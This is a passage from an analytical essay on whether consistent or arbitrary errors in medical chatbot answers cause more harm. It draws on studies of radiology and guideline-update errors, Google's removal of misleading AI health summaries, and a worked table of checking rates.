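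Few studies grade language models' errors by severity. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* does so for chatbots' answers to patients' questions about radiology. On questions about diagnostic confidence, 6.2% of GPT-4o mini's answers were inaccurate or contained clinically significant errors, and another 31.5% were ambiguous or incomplete. The grades don't distinguish errors the model would repeat if asked again from those it wouldn't, so they can't show which type is worse.

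Consistent errors may be more serious on average, for example if they tend to concern common questions about treatment. They could also be less serious, since many popular falsehoods are harmless. The claim that confident errors are the most dangerous needs evidence about how serious these errors are, and none of these studies provides it.

### Correcting an error for everyone at once

Sampling detectors miss consistent errors because the model repeats the same wrong answer, but this repetition also makes the errors easier to report. A developer who receives a complaint can ask the same question, see the same wrong answer, and later test whether a correction worked. If the error is arbitrary, the developer may get the right answer on the first try and close the complaint.

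In January 2026, Google removed some AI-generated health summaries from its search results after an investigation by *The Guardian*. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reports that two of the queries asked for the normal range of liver tests. The summaries gave numerical ranges without accounting for factors such as age and sex, which could have led people with abnormal results to think they were healthy. One outside investigation therefore led Google to remove a misleading answer for everyone who typed those queries.

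However, Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases. According to the news site Storyboard18, variations of the queries still produced summaries at first but stopped within hours. Removing a summary also does not change the model that wrote it.

Researchers can reuse the questions that exposed an error to test later models. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* put the nine questions from Omiye and colleagues to Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. Med-PaLM 2 correctly rejected the false premises about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, but some of its other answers had faults reported in the earlier study. Because it wasn't one of the four models in that study, its correct answers show that a model can avoid these errors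 but don't show whether the developers of the original four fixed them.

Giving a model the right information doesn't always correct it either. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations, giving them the old recommendations together with evidence from the updated guidelines. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes, but only 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct and 77.9% fully incorporated the new guidance. Some of the gaps were dangerous. When two clinicians reviewed 144 incomplete answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, they judged 61 clinically incorrect.

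Retraining may do more. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on older versions of guidelines was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. This suggests new guidance often displaces the old, although the 512 questions from Vladika and colleagues show that it doesn't always.

### When the ranking changes

The example of 1,000 questions, with 50 consistent errors and 150 arbitrary ones, shows how the three factors interact. Suppose that people check 20% of the unanimous answers, that a successful check stops the harm, and that people act on every error that no check catches. Each consistent error that someone acts on costs 1 unit. The table varies the other assumptions:

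| Varying answers that people check | Checks that catch the error | Cost of an arbitrary error | Harm from consistent errors | Harm from arbitrary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 1 | 40 | 120 |
| 80% | All | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | All | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | Half | 1 | 45 | 90 |

If people check all answers equally often, the arbitrary errors do three times as much harm because there are three times as many of them. If a detector prompts people to check 80% of the varying answers, the consistent errors do more harm (50 × 0.8 = 40, compared with 150 × 0.2 = 30). The arbitrary errors would again do more harm if each did twice as much harm as a consistent error, if half of the checks failed, or if the operator had already fixed half of the consistent errors, which would lower their harm from 40 to 20.

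If each uncaught error does equal harm and checks are reliable, consistent errors do more harm in total only if people check more than 73% of the varying answers. Farquhar's claim is therefore most plausible for a system that already catches most of its arbitrary errors, because most of the remaining errors are the consistent ones that form the error floor. In a system with no detector, catching the arbitrary errors first could prevent more harm.

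The counts, harms and checking rates in this example are assumptions. Researchers have measured some of these quantities, but in separate experiments. Tan and colleagues counted both types of error on short factual questions, where severity hardly matters. Villavicencio and colleagues measured checking and acceptance on medical questions, but didn't separate consistent errors from arbitrary ones. Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that checks always work, because participants often followed links or searched and still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

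The largest gaps in the evidence are how much harm consistent errors do compared with inconsistent ones, and how long operators take to correct a consistent error. To compare the harm, researchers could sample a medical model's answers repeatedly, have doctors grade the severity of each error, and record which errors patients or clinicians would act on.
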